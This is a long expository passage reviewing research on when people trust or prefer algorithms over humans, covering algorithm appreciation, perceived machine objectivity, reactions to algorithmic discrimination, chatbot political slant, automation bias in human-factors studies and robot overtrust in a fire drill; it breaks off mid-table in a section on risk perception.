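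In *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary for the think tank Brookings, the two law professors report that 52.2% chose the algorithm overall. When speed and price were equal, 38% chose the algorithm. That rose to 47% if the algorithm was faster and to 57% if it offered a better price, which could mean a lower cost or a larger benefit. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% picked the more accurate one. A better price could partly make up for errors. At equal prices, 26% chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy, compared with 42% when the algorithm had the better price. Access to private information made no significant difference.

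People also tended to keep whichever decision-maker they started with. Of those assigned an algorithm, 62% stayed with it, compared with 58% of those assigned a human.

Bambauer and Risch conclude that consumers judge a decision-maker mainly by what it will do for them, and have a mild initial preference for a human. When neither error rate was known and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. They may have assumed that algorithms make more mistakes, or valued a human decision for its own sake. The assumption about mistakes can't fully explain the preference, because 60% still chose the human when both error rates were low.

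The overall majority for the algorithm is weaker evidence than it looks. The algorithm's share was 61% when it had the better price and 43% when prices were equal. The average of the two is 52%, almost exactly the overall figure, which suggests that the survey never gave the human the better price. Speed shows the same pattern, with 57% choosing the algorithm when it was faster and 48% when speeds were equal. If humans had been cheaper or faster as often as algorithms were, the overall share choosing the algorithm would probably have been below half. The survey is better evidence that people will accept an algorithm in return for a lower price or faster service than that they prefer algorithms.

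In a later study, *In Praise of Computation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the behavioural economist Lucia Reisch found people about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, and many did not move at all. In a preliminary version, *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), they estimated that at least a third of people had a clear preference for one or the other that brief information did not change. The even split may therefore include two groups with firm and opposite views, and a third group that is open to persuasion.

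A larger study by the same researchers and a colleague, *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), did not find the same even split. It surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred a human in every country. A short description of the human's expertise increased that majority by 3 percentage points, and a short description of the algorithm's data reduced it by 11. Giving both reduced it by 8, the sum of the two effects. Among people who had had good experiences with algorithms, the description of the data reversed the preference for a human.

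These surveys are consistent with the 2019 experiments, since a person can give a machine's estimate extra weight and still want a human to make the decision. But they show limits to how far algorithm appreciation extends beyond advice.

### Objections and replies

Participants in the 2019 experiments never learned how accurate the algorithm was, and the 2015 research suggests that their preference might not have lasted if they had. Logg and colleagues reply that people often make real decisions without this information. Forecasts about the climate or conflicts between countries may take decades to check, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. That is true of those cases, but drivers see satellite navigation make mistakes every week. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which algorithm appreciation declined as people got clearer information about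 an adviser's past performance.

However, people sometimes prefer a machine's advice even when they know the machine is imperfect. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose an algorithm's recommendation over a human's in 66% of cases, even though they had read that the two were equally accurate on average. The share rose to 73% when they could adjust the recommendation. The preference may have survived because reading about average accuracy puts people off less than watching individual forecasts miss.

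Another objection is that the tasks were numerical, and people may think machines are especially suited to numbers. The experiments on songs and dating partly answer this, though both still asked for a number and neither asked about the participant's own taste. A stronger reply comes from *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, which used puzzles in which people had to find a word linked to several others. People changed their answers more often after advice from an algorithm than after advice from other people. They also solved fewer of the puzzles, so the extra reliance did not help them. Logg and colleagues accept the objection for matters of personal taste. They cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on software for recommendations of books, films and jokes, and they consider this perfectly reasonable.

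The stakes were also low, usually a raffle ticket for a $10 prize or a bonus of at most a dollar. In the survey by Bambauer and Risch, 56% chose the algorithm for the gift card and 44% chose it for a traffic fine of several hundred dollars. They argue that the effect of stakes is limited, since many people still wanted the algorithm to decide on the fine. The bank loan result supports this, because 58% chose the algorithm there even though a loan matters more than a gift card. But their survey left out criminal sentencing and other grave decisions, and all its choices were hypothetical.

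Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment with real pay in which 64% of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a person to decide how much they earned for a set of tasks. However, participants were generally happier with the decisions people made.

None of this evidence implies that people prefer a machine to a human expert. Logg and colleagues deliberately compared the algorithm with ordinary people, and they acknowledge that a preference for experts may be stronger than any appreciation of algorithms. In an earlier working paper, *Theory of Machine* (2017), Logg found that people preferred an expert to an algorithm in every kind of task tested. They also preferred human advice for subjective decisions, which fits poorly with the 2019 dating result unless participants thought predicting someone else's taste had a right answer.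 *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) finds a similar pattern in a wider set of studies, with aversion more likely when researchers describe the human as an expert and appreciation more likely when they describe a randomly chosen person.

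## The view that people take machines to be more objective

People want more than accuracy from an adviser or decision-maker. A loan applicant, for example, may also want to be sure the lender won't favour a friend or mark down someone with a foreign name. Some researchers argue that people assume machines don't do such things, and therefore prefer a machine when they suspect a person's motives. The market experiment described earlier fits this view, since fear of betrayal put investors off a human adviser but not an algorithm.

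### Why a procedure without a person can seem fair

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when outsiders distrust them. Quantification, he wrote, is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures, and over the following decades federal agencies moved towards more uniform rules for weighing costs and benefits. Experts whose judgment people already accepted needed such rules less. In the 1850s, British actuaries told Parliament that no fixed formula could replace their judgment of whether an insurance company was sound.

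A uniform rule for valuing dams makes it harder to accuse the engineers of favouring one politician's district, even if the values are wrong. But Porter's evidence is about the officials, and doesn't show how much ordinary citizens believed the numbers.

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe a similar ideal among scientists in *Objectivity* (2007). They call it mechanical objectivity, which means recording nature by procedures that keep out the scientist's own wishes and interpretations. The physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical shapes. When he photographed the splashes in the 1890s, he found that they were irregular and that he had been tidying them up. But Daston and Galison also report that by the early twentieth century many scientists found unedited images hard to use and went back to relying on trained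 experts to interpret them. Excluding the scientist's interpretation had removed useful judgment along with the bias, and people make much the same complaint about algorithms.

### Consistent, impartial and accurate

Calling a machine objective can mean at least three things: that it treats the same case the same way every time (consistency), that it has no favourites and no stake in the result (impartiality), or that its answers are close to the truth (accuracy).

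A machine can be impartial, consistent or accurate without being all three. A lottery is impartial, but it isn't consistent or accurate. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy are consistent and impartial but inaccurate. Software that Amazon developed to rate job applicants marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". A program that applies such a penalty to every résumé in the same way is consistent but biased.

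Research on fairness draws similar distinctions. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) lists six tests of a fair procedure that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980: consistency, accuracy, suppression of bias, ethicality, representativeness and correctability, which includes being able to have wrong data replaced. People may think a machine passes some of these tests and fails others.

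The experiments below mostly concern impartiality rather than accuracy, which was the main concern in most of the advice experiments of Logg and colleagues because people have little reason to fear favouritism in an estimate of a stranger's weight.

### The machine heuristic

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested whether the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans affects what people will disclose. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the researchers recruited 160 people online and asked them to find and buy a plane ticket through a human or machine chat agent. The agent gave the flight details and then asked for credit card information, and participants reported whether they intended to provide it. They also responded to five statements that measured how much they trusted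 machines in general.

People were more willing to give their card details to the machine, but the difference depended on how strongly they believed in the rule of thumb. Those who believed in it firmly were more willing to disclose to the machine than those who didn't, while the two groups did not differ in their willingness to disclose to a human. For people who did not believe in it, it made no difference whether the agent was a machine or a human. Sundar and Kim conclude that seeing a machine triggers a belief that some people already hold.

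The researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it at random, so people who hold it may differ in other ways, such as being more used to buying online. They also recorded only what people said they intended to do, and people may be more careful with a real card. Of the three meanings of objectivity, the experiment comes closest to testing impartiality, meaning having no motives of one's own. Sundar suggests that people think machines don't gossip or want to misuse their data. However, the people who run a machine may well want to misuse it, and Sundar warns that criminals could exploit the belief to steal personal information.

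### When an algorithm discriminates

If people think machines have no prejudices, they should be slower to see prejudice in a machine's decisions. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that when a decision led to gender or racial disparities, people were less likely to see it as biased if an algorithm had made it than if a human had. In their account, people think that an algorithm ignores individual characteristics and applies its rules blindly, and they conclude that it treats everyone equally. The Amazon case shows that this inference is a mistake, because an algorithm can apply its rules consistently and still be biased.

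The effect appeared among members of stigmatised groups as well as in the general population. It also made people less willing to act against possible discrimination and more inclined to endorse stereotypes. People who rule out bias as the cause of a disparity may instead attribute it to something about the group that did worse.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies, most of them modelled on the Amazon case. In a typical one, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first screening systematically gave women fewer stars than men. Some read that a human-resources specialist did the screening, and others that an algorithm did. The table gives average ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

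| Study | Participants analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | How objective the screener was | 51 | 25 |
| 1 | 230 | How far prejudice motivated the screener | 54 | 72 |
| 2 | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | 458 | Outrage at the company, before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| 3 | 458 | Outrage at the company, after learning of it | 65 | 60 |
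| 8 | 225 | Whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

People rated the algorithm 51 for objectivity, about the middle of the scale, so they thought it more objective than a recruiter who marked women down, but not especially objective. They also rated it 54 for prejudice, on statements such as that it was sexist or disliked women. The objectivity score is hard to interpret because it averages ratings of whether the screener was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. The first two are closer to accuracy and the third to impartiality. The prejudice score measures impartiality more clearly, and in Study 2 it accounted statistically for the whole difference in outrage.

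That difference had an effect size of 0.42, but the first 240 participants showed no clear gap, and the researchers then recruited several hundred more. A repeat with about 1,500 people in the United Kingdom gave a smaller effect of 0.26. The gap was clear among the British men and borderline among the women, which may mean that people are less forgiving of an algorithm when it discriminates against their own group.

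Study 6 tested the explanation more directly by changing what people knew about the programmers. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.85 when a human had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm had. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83 when it came from a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when it came from a company founded and run by women. So information about an algorithm's makers can remove the benefit of the doubt that people give it. But people may have been reacting partly to the company, so Study 7 left the programmers out and described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as something like a human with its own tastes. The human-like description raised the prejudice score from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. This doesn't fit the theory well, and the researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving of a human-like machine.

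Companies do not necessarily escape blame by using an algorithm. In Study 3, before people knew of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants than at one that used a human. Learning about the discrimination raised their outrage by 41 points when the screener was an algorithm and 49 when it was a human, so outrage at the two companies ended up about equal. Study 4 found that companies also got less praise when an algorithm rather than an employee was responsible for hiring more women.

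The liability result is easier to defend than it may seem, because participants in Study 8, all of them men, read that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice, and a program that has learned a bad pattern may have no such intent. Bigman and colleagues worry that discrimination will meet less resistance if it makes people less angry, but they do not call the weaker outrage irrational.

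One of their results also conflicts with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding on stereotypes. In Study 3, participants rated their agreement that men are statistically better at mathematics than women, and the average was about 20 out of 100 whether the screener was an algorithm or a human.

Teaching people about algorithms may not change their reactions. Study 5 surveyed technology workers in Norway and found that the gap in outrage was largest among those who said they knew most about AI and absent among those who said they knew less than average. In an experiment in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), 716 people considered a hiring case, and explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on their views.

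### People who expect prejudice from humans

People who expect a human to be prejudiced against them have the most to gain from an impartial machine. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, ran three studies with a total of 1,107 people. Women were more likely to choose an algorithm to evaluate them when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman. This suggests that the algorithm's appeal as an impartial judge depends on which human it would replace.

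The evidence on race is less clear. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment with 970 adults in the United States. Participants imagined applying for social welfare and made three choices between pairs of reviewers who would check their eligibility and paperwork. Each reviewer was an algorithm or a government official, with varying amounts of training, and the officials also varied in race and gender.

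Being an official raised a reviewer's chance of being chosen by about 10 percentage points. Five or six years of training raised it by 30 points compared with less than a year. Black participants favoured Black officials over other officials by more than 10 points. The researchers had predicted that Black participants would prefer the algorithm when the only alternative was an official of another race, but these participants showed no clear preference, so the algorithm was no longer at a disadvantage.

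This experiment is unusual because participants directly rated how likely each reviewer was to apply the rules consistently to different people. They rated algorithms and officials about the same, which is surprising because a fixed program can guarantee consistency more easily than any other quality. The odds of a favourable rating for applying equity were 38% higher for officials. Some participants may have taken equity to mean making allowances for people's circumstances, so this result doesn't necessarily mean they thought the algorithm was biased.

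The setting may also matter. Gaozhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study of traffic tickets by Miller and Keiser, in which Black citizens, but not White ones, tended to rate automated decisions higher than those of police officers. Having a welfare form checked carries less risk of mistreatment than being stopped by the police, so people may have less reason to prefer a machine.

People who face discrimination don't always assume that machines are fair. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 45% of Black respondents thought that algorithms for financial decisions were unfair, compared with 25% of White respondents. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%. Pew's questions did not compare algorithms with humans, so some of the Black respondents may have thought that loan officers and judges were worse.

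Sarial-Abi and Giannetti combine an analysis of existing data with four experiments on racial minorities, women and older adults. They find that members of these groups react more negatively to a company when its algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as humans do. This can happen when the training data leave a group out, or when the algorithm uses a stand-in for race, such as a postal code. These reactions fit the idea that people expect machines to be impartial, because sorting people by group breaks that expectation.

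People also disagree about what impartial treatment is. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) examines algorithms designed to favour marginalised groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated these algorithms as highly as ones that treated everyone alike, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. Much of the disagreement came from different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Whether people see an algorithm as impartial therefore depends partly on their politics, not just on its technical design.

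### Why impartial treatment can seem unfair

The belief that machines apply rules blindly can also lower people's opinion of them. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argue that employees see algorithmic decisions as less fair because an algorithm reduces employees to numbers and ignores context. This resembles uniqueness neglect in medicine. Newman and colleagues accept that removing human bias could make a procedure seem fairer, but expected the loss of contextual information to matter more.

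In the paper's first study, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the fairness of the process on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.9 when managers decided and 4.2 when an algorithm did. They thought the algorithm considered slightly more factors than the managers, and just as many numerical ones, such as hours worked. But they thought it gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude, which helped to explain the lower rating. Their complaint was about accuracy, in the sense of using complete information. The study did not measure whether people thought the algorithm was impartial, so they may have considered it less biased than the managers but still less fair.

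A much larger study by Newman and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In it, 1,654 employees of a private university rated the fairness of a possible new process for deciding promotions, pay and layoffs. The process scored 3.35 when an algorithm ran it and 3.52 when a human team did, an effect size of only 0.11. The kind of information mattered slightly more. A process that used numerical factors scored 3.30, and one that used qualities such as leadership scored 3.58, whoever ran it. Part of the apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore be a dislike of being judged by numbers, which people would also feel if a human manager relied on them.

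People still saw an algorithm as less fair when they were told exactly what it considered. In another study, 197 students read about a performance review that covered sales figures, help given to colleagues and a video in which employees put their results in context. They rated the review 4.35 for fairness when a manager conducted it and 3.87 when an algorithm did, although both used the same material. They were also more likely to feel that the algorithm would reduce them to a number.

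Letting a human adjust an algorithm's result helps less than the forecasting experiments suggest. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about a company's annual bonuses. Participants still saw a process in which staff could adjust an algorithm's figures by up to 10% as less fair than one in which staff decided and could consult an algorithm. The findings differ because forecasters who adjust a model gain some control, while employees gain none when somebody else adjusts their bonuses.

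These judgments also depend on the kind of decision. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked 228 people about decisions at work. Some, such as assigning and scheduling work, seemed to need mechanical skills, and others, such as hiring and evaluating staff, seemed to need human ones. People thought algorithms were less fair and less trustworthy than managers at the human tasks, partly because they believed that algorithms lack intuition and can't make subjective judgments. Lee had expected algorithms to seem fairer at these tasks, because they leave more room for favouritism.

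For the mechanical tasks, people rated algorithms and managers as equally fair but gave different reasons. They attributed the managers' fairness to their authority and the algorithms' fairness to efficiency and objectivity. Their belief that algorithms were objective did not lead them to rate algorithms as fairer than managers. Lee's fairness ratings do not separate consistency, impartiality and accuracy, but the reasons people gave suggest that doubts about the algorithms' competence outweighed any advantage in impartiality.

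When people choose whether a human or a machine will make a decision about them, they seem to doubt the machine's accuracy more than its other qualities. In the survey summarised by Brookings, people preferred a human when they did not know the error rates, but split roughly evenly when they knew that the two were equally accurate.

### Whether chatbots seem politically neutral

People can spot an opinion more easily in a chatbot's written answers than in a screening algorithm's score. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers that 24 language models gave to 30 political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly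 more interested in using them.

These results show that people can stop assuming a machine is neutral when they see what it has written. Participants did not rate journalists or politicians on the same questions, so the results don't show whether people consider chatbots more slanted than human sources. A Republican who thinks a chatbot leans left, for example, may think a newspaper leans further left.

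A politically slanted chatbot can still influence people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans talk with chatbots designed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. People moved towards the views of a slanted chatbot even when those views opposed their own party's.

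## The view that trust follows a machine's track record

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a machine they had barely used. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, focus on users such as pilots and plant operators, who may work with the same machines for years. They ask whether people rely on a machine as much as its reliability justifies, and less often whether people prefer machines to humans. In their view, people mostly trust a machine according to how well it has worked, but users often start with mistaken expectations and are slow to correct them.

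### Misuse and disuse

In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system, while the paper-mill operators' rejection of their controllers was disuse. Lee and See also mention the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot so much that they did not take over as it crashed the plane.

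According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. Suppose a hospital installs a program that warns nurses when a patient may have a dangerous infection.

- Performance is what the machine does and has done, such as how many of its past warnings were right.
- Process is how it works, such as whether it uses the blood tests that matter for this patient.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A program for adults may be no use for newborns.

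New users have seen little of a machine's performance, so they often base their trust on its purpose. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what a machine was for began with a high level of this kind of trust. This may help explain why many people choose a forecasting model before they have seen any of its forecasts.

Once people have used a machine, their trust in it depends partly on what kind of faults it has. A small fault with unpredictable results reduces trust more than a large but constant error, because people can learn to correct for the constant one. The loss of trust is also often limited to the machine that failed. In several experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

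### How a delay produces both errors

Lee and See report that trust falls gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after a repair. A simple rule describes this pattern:

change in belief = k × (observed reliability − current belief)

Here k is the share of the gap between expected and actual performance that a person closes in each period. Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions a week and gets 80 right on her own. An automated aid gets 95 right until a sensor fault reduces this to 60, and engineers repair the fault three weeks later. Each week the operator learns how many the aid got right and moves her expectation 30% of the way toward that number, so k is 0.3. She follows the aid whenever she expects it to get more than 80 right.

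| Week | Aid's correct answers | Operator's expectation | What she does | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | Follows the aid | 0 |
| 2 (fault begins) | 60 | 95 | Follows the aid | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 84.5 | Follows the aid | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 77.2 | Decides alone | 0 |
| 5 (after the repair) | 95 | 72.0 | Decides alone | 15 |
| 6 | 95 | 78.9 | Decides alone | 15 |
| 7 | 95 | 83.7 | Follows the aid | 0 |

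The operator loses 40 correct answers through misuse and 30 through disuse, although she has no bias for or against machines. A higher k would shorten both delays, but it would also make her overreact to an ordinary run of bad luck.

The result is worse if she can see how well the aid works only while using it. She then stops using it in week 4, never learns about the repair and loses 15 correct answers every week. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust does not fully recover when a machine improves. The problem applies especially to machines that carry out actions, such as a pump controller, because people can't watch them work without handing over control.

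In research on simulated industrial plants, an equation of this general kind accounted for 60 to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on automation. Lee and See also describe a rare comparison with humans, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator, but the same automatic controller always ran the pump. Trust dropped quickly when the controller's performance declined, whether participants thought it was a human or a machine.

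### Errors with a good but imperfect aid

People have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. This can result in automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other available information contradicts it.

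Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They also had to press the right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

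Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The published paper's abstract reports that people did better without the aid, but this is true only of the events that the aid got wrong. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. It would therefore do more harm than good only if a mistake on one of those 12 events were at least 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the others. That could easily be so in a real cockpit, where a missed engine warning matters far more than a late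 radio call.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. The aid announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Students made as many errors in pairs as they did alone. Requiring them to verify instructions did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Explaining the two types of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission.

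Limited attention probably explains some of these errors. Lee and See cite research in which people detected almost all of a machine's failures when they had nothing else to do, but missed more when they had other tasks. Experienced pilots had the same problem. People were substantially better at detecting failures after they took back manual control for ten minutes. Some researchers consider it reasonable to check a reliable machine only rarely, because checking takes attention away from other work.

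Skitka compared students who had an aid with students who had none, so the results do not show that people rely on machines more than on humans. The students might have checked the gauges just as rarely if a human co-pilot had announced 94% of the events.

### The expectation of near-perfect machines

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with university students. Students with little experience of an automated aid considered it trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why an aid might err. But the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them, so it did not help students match their trust to the aid's reliability.

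Lee and See draw similar lessons from a 2002 paper by Dzindolet and other colleagues. People who expected an automated aid to be perfect could stop using it when they found it was not. They were also more likely to underuse automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

High expectations can make a sharp loss of trust reasonable. Suppose a woman expects a machine to be wrong once in 100 tasks and a colleague to be wrong once in five. If she is right about both, the machine has about a 10% chance of making an error in its first ten tasks, and the colleague has an 89% chance. An early error is a good reason to lower her opinion of the machine, but gives her almost no reason to change her opinion of the colleague. The same reasoning could explain part of what Dietvorst and colleagues observed, since their participants had greatly overestimated the model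 before they saw its forecasts.

A machine's errors on easy tasks may be especially damaging to trust. When other researchers had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid, the aid's failures on easy targets undermined trust. People may assume that a machine that misses something obvious will do even worse on difficult cases. This is a sensible assumption about another person, but the tasks that are difficult for a machine may not be the ones that are difficult for people.

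### Following a robot after it has failed

A fire drill with a robot had a result that the track-record view does not predict. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and a team of engineers asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot to a conference room. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

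While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

According to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes before. In a further test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had come in. Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray.

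People reacted very differently in a computer simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people recruited online to find their way out of two virtual mazes and let them choose before each one whether to use a robot guide. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly, and people who reported trusting the robot were much more likely to use it. However, people reported their trust after choosing, so some may have given an answer that justified their choice.

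According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. Lee and See's account offers another explanation. The robot was labelled as an emergency guide, and people may have thought this purpose mattered more than how well it had found a conference room. Some may also have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. The main experiment did not include a human guide who had just got lost, so it does not show whether participants would have followed a person just as readily.

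### Evidence against a general automation bias

If people defer to machines in particular, they should follow a machine's doubtful advice more often than a human's. One research team tested this with predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The team told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and found no evidence of automation bias. A second experiment gave the same result. These results are compatible with Skitka's findings, because people may rely too heavily on any adviser they consider competent.

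The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Neither adviser's track record can explain this pattern. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision may therefore not prevent discrimination, because the human may reject an algorithm's mistakes about some groups but not others.

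Reliance may also depend on how much people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They usually then saw a correct or incorrect suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

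When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, overconfidence among people with a little knowledge and appropriate reliance among the best informed. But their measure combines responses to right and wrong advice, so the best-informed people may have rejected more good advice. The 16% estimate is also based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest score was 0.86.

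Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points. This is a smaller effect than we would expect if trust follows reliability, although reading about tests is weaker evidence than watching a machine work. Among well-tested advisers, people changed their answers most often for a human, but among advisers still in testing, they did so more often for an algorithm than for a human. People seem to give an unproven machine more credit than an unproven person, which fits the idea that they begin with high expectations of machines.

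*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the American public and found that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, so they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more reluctant to follow a machine. The paper concludes that training can reduce automation bias, but cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and they have not yet worked with these systems as officers.

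Professional experience does not reliably protect people from relying too much on machines. In 2023 research on mammograms, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. A separate study found that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. People may learn from experience where a machine fails, but they may also stop checking it after years without a serious failure.

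### What a track record leaves out

The track-record view can explain why people often trust a machine before they have used it and then lose trust sharply. They start from what its makers say it can do, and the first errors they see show that it performs worse than that. The view explains less about whether people trust those makers, because most of the experiments tested how people respond to a machine's errors rather than to who owns it. Suppose two navigation apps have equally good records, but a chain of petrol stations pays one of them to send drivers past its stations. A driver who knew this might reasonably trust that app less.

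Organisations also influence how far people rely on machines. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths. An automated aid had made an error, but the organisation's established practice also favoured the automated settings, so the operators' personal trust in the system was only part of the cause.

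Lee and See argue that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they know how good any one engineer is. Similarly, most people have little chance to watch a nuclear reactor's safety system at work, so they have to judge the institutions responsible for it.

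## Distrust of earlier technologies and of the institutions behind them

In the 1970s many people did not believe the experts who told them that nuclear reactors were safe. Nuclear power had caused very few deaths, so the experts found the public's fear hard to explain. The engineer Chauncey Starr had estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater in activities they choose, such as skiing, than in ones imposed on them, which suggested one reason for the fear. Psychologists then began to study what people mean when they call a technology risky.

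### Why experts and the public rank risks differently

In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the risk of dying from each, giving the least risky item a 10 and an item twice as risky a 20. Others rated the benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and rated it on nine qualities.

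*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 people in the United States. The table gives their average ratings for three of the technologies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What a rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take the risk involuntarily | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Death or injury comes later | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
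| The people exposed don't know the risk | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
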